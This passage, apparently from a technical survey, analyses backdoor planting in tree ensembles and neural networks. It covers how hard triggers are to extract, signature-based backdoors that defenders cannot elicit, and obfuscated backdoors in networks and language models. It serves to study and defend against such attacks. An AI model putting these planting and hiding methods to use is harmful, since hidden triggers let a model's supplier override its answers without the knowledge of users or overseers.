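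Other researchers have planted backdoors in boosted trees through the training data. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) describes a method for updating a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The researchers used this method to add triggered examples to a clean model, and the backdoor then worked on 100% of triggered test inputs. When they removed the influence of those examples, the success rate fell back to that of the clean model. A defender could do this only if she knew which examples to remove. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024) reports that, for one group of insurance models, the attackers had to add a relatively large number of examples before the model changed its answer.

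### How well the planting worked

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on six datasets, ranging from Iris, with 112 training examples and four features, to MNIST, with 60,000 examples and 784 features. For each rule, they chose the features at random, gave each one a random value from the range in the training data, and picked a random label. They repeated each experiment 20 times and averaged the results.

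In single trees, both methods made the rule work on every triggered test input. On MNIST, retraining took 255 seconds and node expansion took 18. Accuracy on ordinary digits was 88.1% before planting, 87.9% after retraining and 88.0% after node expansion. Accuracy fell most on Iris, from 95.6% to 94.8% after retraining.

The random forests lost even less accuracy:

| Dataset | Trees | Accuracy before | After retraining | After node expansion | Time to retrain (s) | Time to expand (s) |
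|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100 | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.117 | 0.056 |
| Breast Cancer | 200 | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.952 | 1.522 | 0.558 |
| Cod-RNA | 100 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 382.8 | 49.18 |
| MNIST | 200 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 15,261 | 1,831 |
| Sensorless | 200 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 1,001 | 173 |
| Microsoft Malware Prediction | 300 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 1,289 | 489 |

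Both methods again worked on all triggered inputs. Before planting, the MNIST forest assigned the target label to only 9.6% of these inputs. To compare trees and forests more carefully, Huang and colleagues planted different rules in 500 trees and 500 forests for each dataset. The change in accuracy varied much less among the forests, which is consistent with the voting argument.

These results show that planting a random rule barely reduces accuracy. But a random combination of values may be very rare in ordinary data, and a more common trigger could reduce accuracy more.

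The difference between the two methods became clearer when Huang and colleagues planted several rules in the same forest. With nine rules in the Sensorless forest, retraining produced the right label for only 88.9% of triggered inputs. On the malware data, it did so for 99.8%, but accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Node expansion produced the right label for all triggered inputs in both cases, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, it made the trees much larger, since each new rule can add two levels, and its running time on Sensorless rose from 173 seconds for one rule to 16,583 seconds for nine.

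They also tested a benign use, planting rules that keep a label fixed when an input changes slightly. They planted such a rule for each of 200 training examples and tested 50,000 random points from the region around each example. In the original malware forest, 72.5% of the points kept the right label, and both methods raised this to 100%. Only node expansion guarantees the result for untested points, because it can plant a whole interval for each feature, while retraining adds individual points. On this dataset, node expansion lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs from 71.0% to 69.4%.

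### Pruning and outlier detection

A defender who suspects nothing might still remove a planted rule by pruning, a routine way of simplifying decision trees. In the version that Huang and colleagues tested, the user replaces a branch with a single leaf if this does not reduce accuracy on a separate set of clean examples. A planted rule looks vulnerable to this because it contributes nothing on clean data.

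Pruning did little damage to the planted rules. Those planted by node expansion still worked on all triggered inputs, while those planted by retraining worked on 88.6% in the worst case, the Sensorless forest. Node expansion did better because its new comparisons can sit well above the leaves, where pruning them would mean replacing a large and useful part of the tree.

Huang and colleagues had more success with a defence that looks for unusual inputs. They tried two ways of measuring how unusual an input is. One uses the share of trees that disagree with the ensemble's answer:

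loss(M, x) = 1 − (votes for the winning label) / n

An input is suspicious if its loss exceeds the average loss on clean test data by more than a chosen threshold. This test exploits the planter's decision to alter only a bare majority of trees. If 101 of 200 trees classify a triggered 3 as an 8 and the other 99 still classify it as a 3, the loss is 99/200, or 0.495. An ordinary digit that usually gets 170 votes has a loss of 30/200, or 0.15. The planter could hide the difference by altering more trees, but this would take longer and might reduce accuracy further.

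The other measure compares the paths that inputs take through the forest. The defender records the path each input follows in every tree. For a new input, she finds the clean training example with the same predicted label whose paths match most closely. If even that match is poor, the input is suspicious. For example, a 3 with a white patch may get the label 8, but it reaches that label through different leaves than a real 8 would.

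Both measures separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones very well. This weakens the case that the planted rules are stealthy, at least against a defender who can read the model and who receives triggered inputs. She would still get false alarms, because an input can be unusual without being triggered. She also wouldn't have the rule itself, only a set of inputs that may have triggered it.

### How extraction works

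In principle, a defender can extract a rule from the forest without any triggered inputs. She uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for numbers that make a logical formula true. She describes the forest to the solver in terms of joint paths. A joint path consists of one path from each tree, and its label is the one that gets the most votes from those paths.

The defender asks the solver to find a set of features G′ and a value bᵢ for each of them, such that both of these conditions hold:

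- An input gets the label y exactly when it follows a joint path with label y.
- Every input with fᵢ ∈ [bᵢ − ε, bᵢ + ε] for all i in G′ gets the label y, whatever its other features are.

She begins with a single feature. If the solver finds no solution for any label, she allows two features, then three, and so on.

Huang and colleagues say that a set G′ found in this way must include all the features of the planted rule. Their own retrained Iris tree is a counterexample. A petal width of 0.7 alone makes that tree predict "versicolor", so the solver could return a rule with only that feature and miss sepal width. It could also return the rule that a petal width of 0.3 means setosa, which is true of the tree but is not the planted rule. The exact method finds short rules that hold for the model, whether or not somebody planted them.

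The size of the formula is a more immediate problem, because it has to cover all the joint paths, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of trees. The MNIST forest has 200 trees with an average of 2,401 unlearned paths each. Those paths alone give about 10⁶⁷⁶ combinations, including contradictory ones that could be ruled out.

Huang and colleagues therefore use a cheaper method, which starts with outlier detection:

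1. The defender collects some inputs and picks out the suspicious ones.
2. She records the joint paths that these inputs follow. This gives her a short list of suspected joint paths in place of the full set.
3. She asks the solver to start from an ordinary training example x and find an input x′ that follows one of the suspected paths and differs from x in at most m features.
4. She notes which features changed and what their new values are. After repeating the search with other examples, she takes the most frequent combination as the extracted rule.
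5. If no combination is frequent enough, she increases m by one and tries again.

A trigger changes the label of many different inputs in the same way, so the solver should have to set the same few pixels to make an ordinary 3 or an ordinary 5 follow the suspected paths. Huang and colleagues argue that the search in step 3 is NP-complete.

### What the extraction recovered

For the extraction experiment, Huang and colleagues planted one rule per dataset with each of the two methods. In the table below, fᵢ is feature i.

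| Dataset | Planted condition | Recovered after retraining | Recovered after node expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | f₁ = 2.5, f₃ = 0.7 | f₃ = 0.7 | f₁ = 2.5, f₃ = 0.7 |
| Breast Cancer | f₁ = 15, f₁₃ = 50, f₂₈ = 0.3 | f₁₃ = 50.47 | f₁ = 15, f₁₃ = 50, f₂₈ = 0.3 |
| Cod-RNA | f₄ = 0.5, f₇ = 0.6 | f₀ = 0.73, f₄ = 0.5, f₇ = 0.6 | f₀ = 0.73, f₄ = 0.5, f₇ = 0.6 |
| MNIST | f₇₂₂ = 0.1, f₇₂₃ = 0.7, f₇₅₁ = 0.4 | f₇₂₂ = 0.12, f₇₂₃ = 0.68, f₇₅₁ = 0.43 | f₇₂₂ = 0.1, f₇₂₃ = 0.7, f₇₅₁ = 0.4 |
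| Sensorless | f₂ = 0.7, f₄₅ = 0.13 | f₂ = 0.70 | f₂ = 0.7, f₄₅ = 0.13 |
| Malware | f₂ = 2,978,096, f₂₆ = 1,643,100 | f₂ = 1,857,502, f₃ = 97,831, f₂₆ = 993,128 | f₂ = 2,978,096, f₃ = 97,830, f₂₆ = 1,643,100 |

After node expansion, the extractor found every planted feature with its correct value. Huang and colleagues call this precise, although the recovered rules for Cod-RNA and the malware data each contain an extra feature. For Sensorless, they list the label as 5 in the planted rule and 2 in the recovered one, and don't explain the difference.

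The results after retraining were less accurate. Three of the six recovered rules contain only one feature. In tests by Huang and colleagues, these three produced the target label 76.7% of the time on Iris, 86.6% on Sensorless and 51.8% on Breast Cancer. The last figure is little better than guessing, since Breast Cancer has only two labels. The other three rules worked every time, even the malware rule, whose values are far from the planted ones. Huang and colleagues explain this by saying that a model trained on triggered examples learns a range of rules that work, and the extractor finds one of them. The retrained Iris tree shows how this can happen, because it ignores sepal width.

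In *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, a tutorial on the same group's software, Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained a decision tree on smartphone sensor data to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. They planted a rule with features 2, 13 and 442 by adding 184 triggered examples to a training set of 7,209, which took about 44 seconds. Extraction took about 115 seconds and produced 16 candidate rules. All of them included feature 442, but none included feature 2. The most common candidate combined feature 442 with feature 52, which was not part of the planted rule. Berthier and colleagues suggest taking a vote among the candidates, but here the vote would choose a partly wrong rule.

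Extraction was also slower than planting in all six of the forests that Huang and colleagues tested:

| Dataset | Extraction after retraining (s) | Compared with planting | Extraction after node expansion (s) | Compared with planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5.3 | 45 times as long | 19.4 | 346 times as long |
| Breast Cancer | 439 | 288 times | 507 | 909 times |
| Cod-RNA | 1,276 | 3.3 times | 1,637 | 33 times |
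| MNIST | 23,144 | 1.5 times | 31,251 | 17 times |
| Sensorless | 1,741 | 1.7 times | 1,803 | 10 times |
| Malware | 12,065 | 9.4 times | 13,378 | 27 times |

The comparison is rough, because the planting times are averages over 20 random rules and each extraction time is for one rule. Huang and colleagues consider the times consistent with their theoretical result that extraction is harder. But the ratio of extraction time to planting time does not grow with the amount of computation. On MNIST, where planting by retraining took over four hours, extraction took about 1.5 times as long. Six measurements like these can't establish whether the gap is exponential or just a constant factor.

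Huang and colleagues also helped the extractor by giving it the clean training data and a sample of 100 inputs, 50 of which were triggered. They set the limit m to three changed features, and no planted rule had more than three. Someone with 50 triggered inputs has already completed elicitation, even if she doesn't know which inputs they are. The experiment therefore tested how well she can infer the rule from examples of the trigger.

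A bank that has just received a loan classifier would be in a much weaker position, because its random spot checks are unlikely to include a triggered application. Without one, outlier detection can flag only ordinary applications, and the solver would search along joint paths unrelated to the backdoor.

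## What the NP-completeness result shows and does not show

Huang and colleagues prove that one step of their method for extracting planted rules from tree ensembles is NP-complete. Since planting a rule takes only polynomial time, they conclude that planted rules are stealthy, but the proof shows only that this one step is hard.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns the step in which the defender starts from an ordinary training example x and looks for a changed input x′ such that

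‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ m and x′ follows some joint path in Σ′

The expression on the left counts the features in which x′ and x differ. Σ′ is the set of suspected joint paths, all of which end in the label y. Theorem 1 states that this problem is NP-complete, given Σ′, a fixed m and a set of training examples.

The problem is in NP because a proposed x′, given as a list of changed features and their new values, can be checked quickly. Huang and colleagues show that it is also NP-hard by translating 3-SAT into a forest. Each variable becomes a feature and each clause becomes a small tree. For the clause (P or not-Q or S), the tree first tests P and returns "true" if P is true. Otherwise it tests Q and returns "true" if Q is false. If Q is true, it returns the value of S, so only one of the tree's four leaves is labelled "false".

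A plain majority vote among the clause trees would accept an assignment that satisfies just over half of the clauses. The proof therefore adds trees that always answer "false". With n clause trees and n − 1 always-false trees, "true" wins only if every clause tree votes for it. For Cook's formula with four clauses, this gives seven trees, and "true" needs four votes. (The proof puts the total at 2n and mentions an always-true tree. Including that tree changes nothing, because "true" then needs n + 1 votes.)

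Σ′ is the set of all joint paths that end in "true". Because m is the number of variables, the defender may change every feature of x. A suitable x′ then exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast method for finding x′ would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

### An earlier proof about evasion

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) already used a similar translation in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. They study evasion, where an attacker looks for the smallest change to an input that alters its label. Their trees output numbers, and the label depends on whether the sum is positive, so the translation needs no always-false trees. For a formula with 13 clauses, each tree outputs 1 if its clause holds and −13 if it does not. The sum is 13 if every clause holds and at most −1 otherwise. Finding any input with a positive sum is therefore NP-complete, even with no limit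 on its distance from x.

The reduction by Huang and colleagues only requires finding an input that the forest labels "true", as in the earlier proof. They argue that their problem is different because x′ must also stay within m changes and follow a suspected path. But neither condition adds a restriction in the reduction, since m allows every feature to change and Σ′ contains every joint path with the right label. None of the forests in the reduction contains a planted rule.

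Kantchelian and colleagues say their result is worst-case and warn that forests built by common learning algorithms may be easy to evade in practice. In experiments that support this, they rewrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, and a solver handled all the common models in acceptable time. On a digit recognition task, tree ensembles were the easiest models to evade. A faster approximate method produced over 11 million misleading inputs, which they used to train a more robust model.

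### A short list of paths makes the search easy

The theorem includes Σ′ in the problem but does not specify how the defender receives it. Huang and colleagues do not discuss this, although the difficulty depends on it.

The comparisons on a joint path confine each feature to a single interval. If one tree requires a pixel to be above 0.05 and two others require it to be at most 0.3 and at most 0.12, the pixel must lie between 0.05 and 0.12. A defender with a list of joint paths therefore does not need a solver. She skips any path with an empty interval, since no input can follow it. For each remaining path and each training example, she counts the features that lie outside their intervals. If there are at most m, she moves them inside, and the result is the x′ she is looking for. This takes time proportional to the number of paths times the number of examples times the number of features,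 regardless of m.

In the extraction experiments, the defender had 100 inputs, each following one joint path, so her list had at most 100 entries. With 60,000 training digits of 784 pixels each, the count needs about 4.7 billion comparisons, which take about five seconds at a billion per second. The published extraction times for MNIST are six to nine hours. These times may include other work, but the supposedly NP-complete step did not have to be slow.

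This shortcut does not apply to the reduction, because the reduction's list of paths is exponentially long. Each clause tree has three "true" leaves, so n clauses give 3ⁿ joint paths that end in "true". Cook's formula has 81 of them. At most nine are free of contradictions, because only nine assignments satisfy the formula and each follows one path. A formula with 1,200 clauses has about 10⁵⁷² such paths. A reduction has to run in polynomial time, so it cannot write them all out. The proof therefore works only if the forest itself defines Σ′, for instance as "all joint paths that end in y".

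A defender with no suspicious inputs does face that version of the problem. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, show that she can describe the forest compactly by giving the solver one formula per tree. The search can still be enormous, so their program deletes branches that contradict the question. If the solver runs out of time, the program splits one feature's range in two and tries each part separately.

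### Small triggers allow exhaustive search

Theorem 1 describes m as fixed, but in the proof m is the number of variables and grows with the formula. If m really is constant, exhaustive search takes polynomial time, even when the forest defines the paths implicitly. Huang and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from how trees work. If a forest compares a pixel with nine different constants, these divide the pixel's range into ten cells, and the forest treats all values within a cell alike. With d features and at most c cells per feature, the defender has to try at most

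(d choose m) × cᵐ

changed versions of x. A digit has 784 pixels, so there are 80,007,984 ways to choose three of them. The next table assumes ten cells per pixel and a computer that can run a million images a second through the forest.

| Pixels changed (m) | Sets of pixels | Changed images to try | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 8.0 × 10¹⁰ | 22 hours |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 5 years |
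| 10 | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10³² | 7 × 10¹⁸ years |

A polynomial-time search can still take too long to be practical. If each of the 256 grey levels has its own cell, searching for even a three-pixel trigger takes about 42 years. Knowing the trigger's shape helps far more than using a faster computer. For example, the 2 × 2 patch has only 729 possible positions.

The defender probably cannot avoid the growth in m. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024) study nearly the same question for forests with only yes-or-no features, namely whether changing at most k features of a given input can flip its label. They show that this problem is W[1]-hard in k, even if every tree has constant size. W[1]-hard problems probably have no algorithm that runs in time f(k) × nᶜ, where c does not depend on k.

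A planter can exploit this by choosing a larger trigger. If she alters 101 trees and each tests one feature of the rule, she can use up to 101 pixels without altering any more trees. The rules in the extraction experiments had only two or three features.

### A trigger has to work on every input

A change that makes the forest classify one particular 3 as an 8 may be a natural adversarial example, whereas a trigger has to work on every input that carries it. The defender is therefore looking for a rule such that the forest outputs y for all inputs that satisfy it. Questions of this "exists, for all" form belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP. Most theorists believe Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP, because a proposed answer may itself be hard to check.

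*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), by Barceló and colleagues, analyses two problems in explaining a classifier's decisions. The first is to find the smallest number of an input's features that must be flipped to change its label. The second is to find the smallest "sufficient reason", a set of features whose values in the input guarantee the label whatever the other features are. If a planted rule always works, the trigger's features are a sufficient reason for the label of any triggered input, though not necessarily the smallest one.

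For a single decision tree, the defender can find the smallest change by checking each leaf. She can also quickly check whether a rule forces a label by looking at which leaves a matching input can reach. But *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) summarizes results by Barceló showing that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for one tree, and Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* that even checking a proposed rule for a random forest is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as confirming that a formula has no satisfying assignment. The forest that Huang and colleagues build from a 3-SAT formula illustrates this, since it labels every input "false" exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Audemard and colleagues also show that deciding whether a sufficient reason with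 at most k features exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

| Question | Single decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features of this input flip its label? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Does this rule force the label on every matching input? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do at most k features of this input force its label? | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The problem remains hard even when the trigger is small. Ordyniak and colleagues also consider rules that force a label and are not tied to a particular input, which is close to what the exact extraction method looks for. In forests, finding the smallest such rule is coNP-hard even if the rule and every tree have constant size. The defender can try every set of three pixels on one image, but she may be unable to confirm that a set works on every possible image. An extended version of the paper, by Ordyniak, Paesani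 and colleagues (2025), traces many of these hardness proofs to the problem of deciding whether a model gives all inputs the same label.

In this respect, exact extraction can be harder than Theorem 1 shows. But a defender rarely needs a guarantee for every possible input, since most possible inputs look like noise. If she accepts a rule that works on at least 95% of 500 ordinary digits, she can check any proposed rule by running the forest 500 times, so this version of the problem is in NP.

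### The forests that planting produces

The forests in the proof encode logical formulas, and nearly half of their trees ignore the input. A planter instead delivers forests trained on data and then altered in a particular way. Establishing stealth would require a proof of average-case hardness for those forests. Huang and colleagues do not give one, and there are reasons to doubt that such hardness holds for node expansion.

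Node expansion guarantees the planted label by making a majority of the trees each vote for it. Audemard and colleagues study sets of features that force a label in this way, which they call majoritary reasons, and give a fast method for finding one. The method starts with all the features of an input and tries removing them one at a time. It restores a feature if the remaining ones no longer force the label in more than half of the trees. Because it checks each tree separately, it doesn't need to check combinations of paths.

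Suppose a defender applies this method to an image of a 3 that contains the trigger and that a 200-tree forest classifies as an 8. The trigger has three pixels, spread over 101 altered trees, and no other tree votes for 8. As long as the three trigger pixels stay fixed, all 101 trees will output 8, so she can remove any other pixel. If she removes a trigger pixel, about 34 trees can give a different output. Most of them would classify the image as a 3 again, so she has to put the pixel back. She ends up with exactly the three trigger pixels, whatever order she tries the pixels in. For a forest with a million nodes, roughly the size of the MNIST forest, this takes under a billion steps.

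This argument follows from how node expansion works, but Huang and colleagues did not test it. It requires one triggered input and white-box access. If some unaltered trees also vote for 8, their votes may make up for a missing trigger pixel, especially when the trigger has many pixels and each controls only a few trees.

A defender without a triggered input could look for signs of editing. For each trigger pixel, node expansion inserts the same pair of comparisons into about 34 trees. Ordinary training is unlikely to isolate the same narrow interval in so many trees, particularly if few training examples fall inside it. Counting such pairs takes polynomial time and might reveal the whole rule, much as counting negations reveals Professor Grouse's secret assignment. Huang and colleagues report no such test. A planter could respond by varying the interval from tree to tree, or could retrain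 the model instead, which leaves no fixed pattern.

### Forests designed to be easy to check

A customer could also insist on a type of forest that is easy to analyse. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) show that checking whether an attacker can evade a "large-spread" forest takes polynomial time. A forest is large-spread if any two thresholds that different trees use for the same feature are more than 2k apart, where k is the largest change the attacker can make.

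Suppose one tree compares a feature with 10, another compares it with 12, the input's value is 11, and k = 2. The attacker must lower the value to change the first tree's answer and raise it to change the second's, so he cannot change both. Such conflicts prevent a checker from analysing the trees separately. If the thresholds are 12 and 17, the gap of 5 exceeds 2k, so no value is within k of both thresholds and this conflict cannot arise.

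In a large-spread forest, attacks on different trees therefore use different features and never conflict. The checker finds the smallest attack on each tree, sorts these attacks by size, combines just enough of them, starting with the smallest, to control a majority, and compares their total size with k. For m trees with N nodes in all, this takes time proportional to N + m log m.

The backdoor search measures a change by the number of features it affects. Under that measure, the definition of a large-spread forest implies that no two of its trees may test the same feature. A planter could no longer share three trigger pixels among 101 trees, because each altered tree would need its own trigger pixel.

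Ordinary forests do not meet the condition. When Calzavara and colleagues trained forests with scikit-learn, a standard library, every pair of trees violated it, because trees reuse important features and often learn the same thresholds. Selecting a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is itself NP-hard, so their training method also moves thresholds apart. The resulting forests took seconds to verify and resisted evasion better than ordinary ones, but were somewhat less accurate on unaltered data.

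Small changes to the problem can make it hard again. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that verification is NP-hard for large-spread boosted trees. The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) shows that when the limit is on the combined size of the changes, verification can be NP-complete even if each tree makes only one comparison. If the limit is instead that at most m features can change, verifying those one-comparison trees is easy. With two labels, the checker computes the largest gain from changing each feature and picks the m features with the largest gains.

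### Forging a watermark

Hardness proofs for tree watermarks also concern the worst case and may not apply to the forests people train. *Watermarking Decision Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro et al., 2024) describes a scheme in which the owner chooses a signature with one bit per tree and a secret set of training examples. She trains the forest so that each tree classifies those examples correctly if its bit is 0 and wrongly if it is 1. To claim the forest, a thief needs examples that produce the pattern for his own signature.

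Their proof that forging such an example is NP-hard also reduces from 3-SAT, with one tree per clause. The false signature is all zeros, so every tree must output "true". The proof needs no always-false trees, because the signature fixes each tree's output.

Calzavara and colleagues call this a theoretical guarantee, but they also tested whether an SMT solver could forge examples for ten random signatures on trained forests. The solver started from real test examples and could change each feature by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a breast cancer dataset, the forged sets were at most 14% as large as the genuine one, even with ε = 0.9, because the solver found no suitable input for most of the formulas. On the ijcnn1 dataset, whose forest had more than twice as many leaves, the forged set averaged 1% of the genuine size at ε = 0.1, and a single signature took more than four hours at ε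 = 0.3.

On images of handwritten 2s and 6s, the solver forged sets about as large as the genuine one once ε reached 0.7. The forged images were visibly distorted, and an ordinary forest classified only 62% of them correctly, compared with 99% of the genuine set. The theorem applies equally to all three datasets, so the differences between their results must come from the data and the trained forests.

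## Backdoors that check a digital signature

The hardness proofs for tree ensembles cover the worst case and may not apply to the forests a planter delivers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a construction that works with any training procedure and whose guarantee does cover the delivered models, assuming only that one-way functions exist. The planter adds a check to the finished classifier that overrides its answer only when one part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest.

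### A simpler version with a checksum

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a check that needs no cryptography. The planter divides the numbers in the input into n groups and picks a secret string v of n random bits, one for each group. An input passes if, in every group, the count of non-negative numbers is odd when the group's bit is 1 and even when it is 0. When an input passes, the network outputs the sign of one particular number in it, so someone who knows v can also choose the output.

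To trigger the backdoor, she flips the sign of one number in each group that has the wrong parity. With 128 groups, this takes about 64 flips on average and never more than 128, plus at most one more to set the answer.

An ordinary input is extremely unlikely to pass. Because v is random, any given input has the right parity in each group with probability 1/2, so it passes a 128-bit check with probability

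(1/2)¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁹

A tester who can only submit inputs is very unlikely to find one that passes. Each failed query rules out only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible values of v. If she submitted a billion queries a second for a century, her chance of success would be about 10⁻²⁰, however much computing power she used to choose the queries. The checksum backdoor is therefore already black-box undetectable, and this result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

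The checksum backdoor's secret, v, is easy to steal. Anyone who can read the model can see v and trigger the backdoor at will. A customer who has bought enough triggered inputs can also work out v without reading the model, because all her inputs have the same parities. Replacing the checksum with a digital signature solves both problems.

### How the signature version works

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

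- Key generation produces a secret signing key and a public verification key.
- Signing takes the signing key and a message, and returns a string of bits called the signature.
- Verification takes the verification key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects.

Software companies, for example, sign their updates so that a customer's computer can check that an update is genuine before installing it. The computer needs only the verification key, which doesn't help anyone sign an update.

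A secure signature scheme must resist a forger who has the verification key and can request signatures on polynomially many messages of her choice. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if she has only a negligible chance of producing a valid pair of message and signature that she did not receive, so even a new signature for a message that was already signed counts as a forgery. Cryptographers can build such a scheme from any one-way function.

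The planter generates a pair of keys and treats each input as three parts: a long string w, a single bit y, and a string σ that is as long as a signature. If h is the honest classifier, the backdoored one is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)
h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The classifier h̃ contains the verification key, and the signing key is the backdoor key. To trigger the backdoor, the key holder sets y to 0 to make the classifier output +1 or to 1 to make it output −1, signs (w, y), and replaces σ with the signature. If signatures have n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

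The input needs enough bits that can change without anyone noticing to hold the signature. Signatures in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, have 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits. The last few digits of a loan amount can't hold one, so the dishonest provider would need something like a scanned document attached to the application.

Images have more room for a signature. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, hid a message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of pixel values, where the change is invisible. They used two standard image collections, CIFAR-10, with ten classes, and ImageNet, with a thousand. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, enough to hold an Ed25519 signature but too few for the roughly 19,000 bits of a signature from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. With a valid signature, accuracy on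 CIFAR-10 fell from 92.29% to 0.80%. It did not change when they put the message and signature in the wrong pixels.

However, the check was slow. Extracting the message and a Dilithium2 signature from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the picture with a small network. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's answers, so a customer who knows how fast the model should run might still notice the delay.

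### From a triggered input to a forged signature

The security proof rests on the fact that h̃ and h can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Suppose an efficient program could take the full description of h̃ and find an input on which the two classifiers differ. A forger could then use it to attack the signature scheme:

1. She takes the verification key of the person whose signature she wants to forge.
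2. She trains an honest classifier and attaches the check, which requires only the verification key.
3. She runs the program on the result.
4. The input that the program finds contains a valid signature, which nobody gave her.

If the scheme is unforgeable, no such program can exist.

The backdoor is therefore undetectable to a tester with only black-box access. She gets the same answers from h̃ as from h until she submits a valid signature, so her advantage in distinguishing them is at most her chance of forging one.

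Preservation follows as well, since an undetectable backdoor always leaves accuracy almost unchanged. Verifiability is perfect, since the verification algorithm accepts every genuine signature.

The proof of non-replicability concerns a customer who has bought triggered inputs and tries to make a new one. Her new input can't contain a valid signature unless she forges one. At best, she can find a natural adversarial example, unrelated to the backdoor. An outsider who has bought nothing could do this equally well. He generates his own pair of keys, replaces the model's verification key with his own, and follows the customer's strategy. Whenever the customer would buy a triggered input, he makes one with his own signing key. The natural adversarial example he finds also works on the original model, so the purchases gave the customer no advantage.

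A signature is valid only for the application that the provider signed. A password would not offer this protection, because a customer who bought it once could paste it into any application.

The signature backdoor therefore fits the pattern of Professor Grouse's problem. The planter generates a pair of keys and adds a small program to the model, while eliciting the backdoor behavior without the secret key is as hard as forging a signature. This is also the kind of hardness the problem requires, because a forger fails on almost all the keys that a planter might generate.

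### A defender who can read the model

White-box access makes most of the defender's tasks easy. A programmer at the bank who reads the loan classifier's code detects the backdoor when she finds a routine that verifies signatures, which a loan classifier without a backdoor would not need. She can read the backdoor's rule, meaning its trigger condition and forced answer, from the same lines of code. She can remove the backdoor by deleting the routine.

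The verification key even helps her investigate. By running the routine on old applications, she can find every one that used the backdoor.

But she still can't produce a triggered application, because the model contains the verification key and not the signing key. The forgery argument holds even for a program that reads the full description of h̃, so elicitation is just as hard for her as for someone limited to queries. She can see what the backdoor does by editing a copy of the model so that the check always accepts, but this doesn't give her an input that triggers the original.

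A check may be harder to recognise if the planter delivers a neural network, which has no lines of code to read. The planter can convert the check, like any logical circuit, into a network of the same depth and run it alongside the ordinary one. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to write the verification algorithms of certain lattice-based signature schemes as networks with only four layers. They expect these to look more like naturally trained networks, but they could not prove that the backdoor is undetectable to someone who reads the weights. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic checks directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They describe the resulting backdoors as impossible for a defender to trigger but not completely undetectable.

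One way to make the check shallow is for the signer to append a complete record of the verification computation to the signature. The model then only has to check many small steps, each involving a few bits, and accept if all are correct. This technique also matters for tree ensembles, because the forests in the NP-completeness proof by Huang and colleagues have the same structure, with one small tree per condition and enough always-false trees that every condition must hold.

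One could therefore build a forest that outputs "true" only for inputs with a valid signature. Finding such an input would be hard on average, not just in the worst case. But this forest would be useless as a classifier because it labels every ordinary input "false". Building one that also classifies ordinary inputs well is a separate problem. Goldwasser and colleagues do not discuss forests.

### Hiding the check with obfuscation

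To defeat a defender who reads the model, the planter has to make the check unrecognisable. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites another program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation defines this precisely for circuits built from "and", "or" and "not" gates. It has two requirements:

- The obfuscated circuit gives the same output as the original on every input.
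- If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell an obfuscated version of one from an obfuscated version of the other.

For example, "P and (Q or R)" always has the same value as "(P and Q) or (P and R)". The second formula has one more gate, so one adds an idle gate to the first to make them the same size. After obfuscation, nobody can efficiently work out which formula a circuit came from.

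This guarantee does not directly cover backdoors, because a backdoored classifier and an honest one give different outputs on triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore concluded that obfuscating the signature check would not be enough to prove white-box undetectability. They left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

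*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) achieves both properties for models that the provider obfuscates before delivery. An honest provider trains a network, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest provider does the same but adds a check to the circuit just before obfuscating it.

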